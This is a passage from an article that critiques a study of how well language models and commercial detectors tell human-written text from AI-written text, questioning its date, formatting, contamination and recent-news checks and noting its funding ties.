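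The edit is better evidence than the explanations, but a text about an old election or a discontinued phone still shows its age even with the year changed. The test shows that the written years rarely decide a verdict, but the apparent age of the text could still matter. The researchers also counted only changed verdicts, so they would have missed smaller shifts in the model's estimate. And if Opus used the date argument as often in this sample as elsewhere, it did so for only about 22 of the sample's fully human texts. The reverse edit, adding old dates to new machine texts, would test more directly whether a date can help machine writing escape detection.

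### What the high scores leave untested

Desai and colleagues report no similar test of format, length or topic for their human-or-AI verdicts, in either the main text or the appendix on that task. They did check length and topic when they asked models to name a text's human author. In one check, Opus named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time when given only five keywords about its topic, compared with 76% when given the full text.

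The models should be tested for reliance on formatting because they can detect it. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash, it cited a mixture of curly and straight apostrophes with stray spaces after them, and described these artifacts as much more specific to Gemini than the style was. The story came from StoryScope, a collection that also supplies human and machine texts for the human-or-AI test. Fable's explanation may not describe what it really used, but changing only a text's formatting and seeing whether the answer changes could check this.

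Pooling 24 datasets reduces the risk that any one collection's quirks distort the results. Nobody had fitted the language models to the datasets' labels, so they had no obvious way to learn that, for example, a double space means "human" in one of them. A cue could help a model only if the model already associated it with human or machine writing. But many of the datasets could share such a cue. Human texts from the web tend to be older and messier than text straight from a generator, so a detector that classified untidy text as human would do well on many of these collections. The pool includes texts from Jabarian and Imas, whose missing full stops and spaces are cues of this kind, and texts from Epoch AI, so the three studies aren't fully independent.

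The models may also have seen public datasets during training. To check, Desai and colleagues tested Opus and Sol on 200 stories that people or AI models wrote after Opus and Sol had finished training. Accuracy on prose was 98.7% for Opus and 96.5% for Sol, slightly below their scores on older fiction. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the high accuracy, but new stories can contain the same formatting and style cues as old ones.

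A second check used 1,000 American news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, published after all the tested models had come out. Nobody knew whether people or AI had written the articles, so the researchers used Pangram's verdicts as the correct answers. Pangram labelled 188 articles AI and 812 human. Carbon flagged 78% of the articles labelled AI and 0.5% of those labelled human, while Opus flagged 77% and 3.4%.

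This test measures agreement with Pangram. If Pangram and a language model share a shortcut, they will agree on the articles that mislead them both, and the test will count those errors as correct. When they disagree, either one could be wrong. Carbon flagged articles that Pangram had labeled human at about 50 times its false positive rate on the older texts. Carbon may have made more mistakes on current news, or Pangram may have missed some machine-written articles.

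One of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram, which paid for some of the research with credits. Another works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The main result doesn't obviously favour Pangram, since general-purpose models can match its detector, and Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents compared with $376 for Pangram. The paper's use of Pangram's verdicts as the correct answers for recent news is a bigger concern, and would be regardless of who wrote it.
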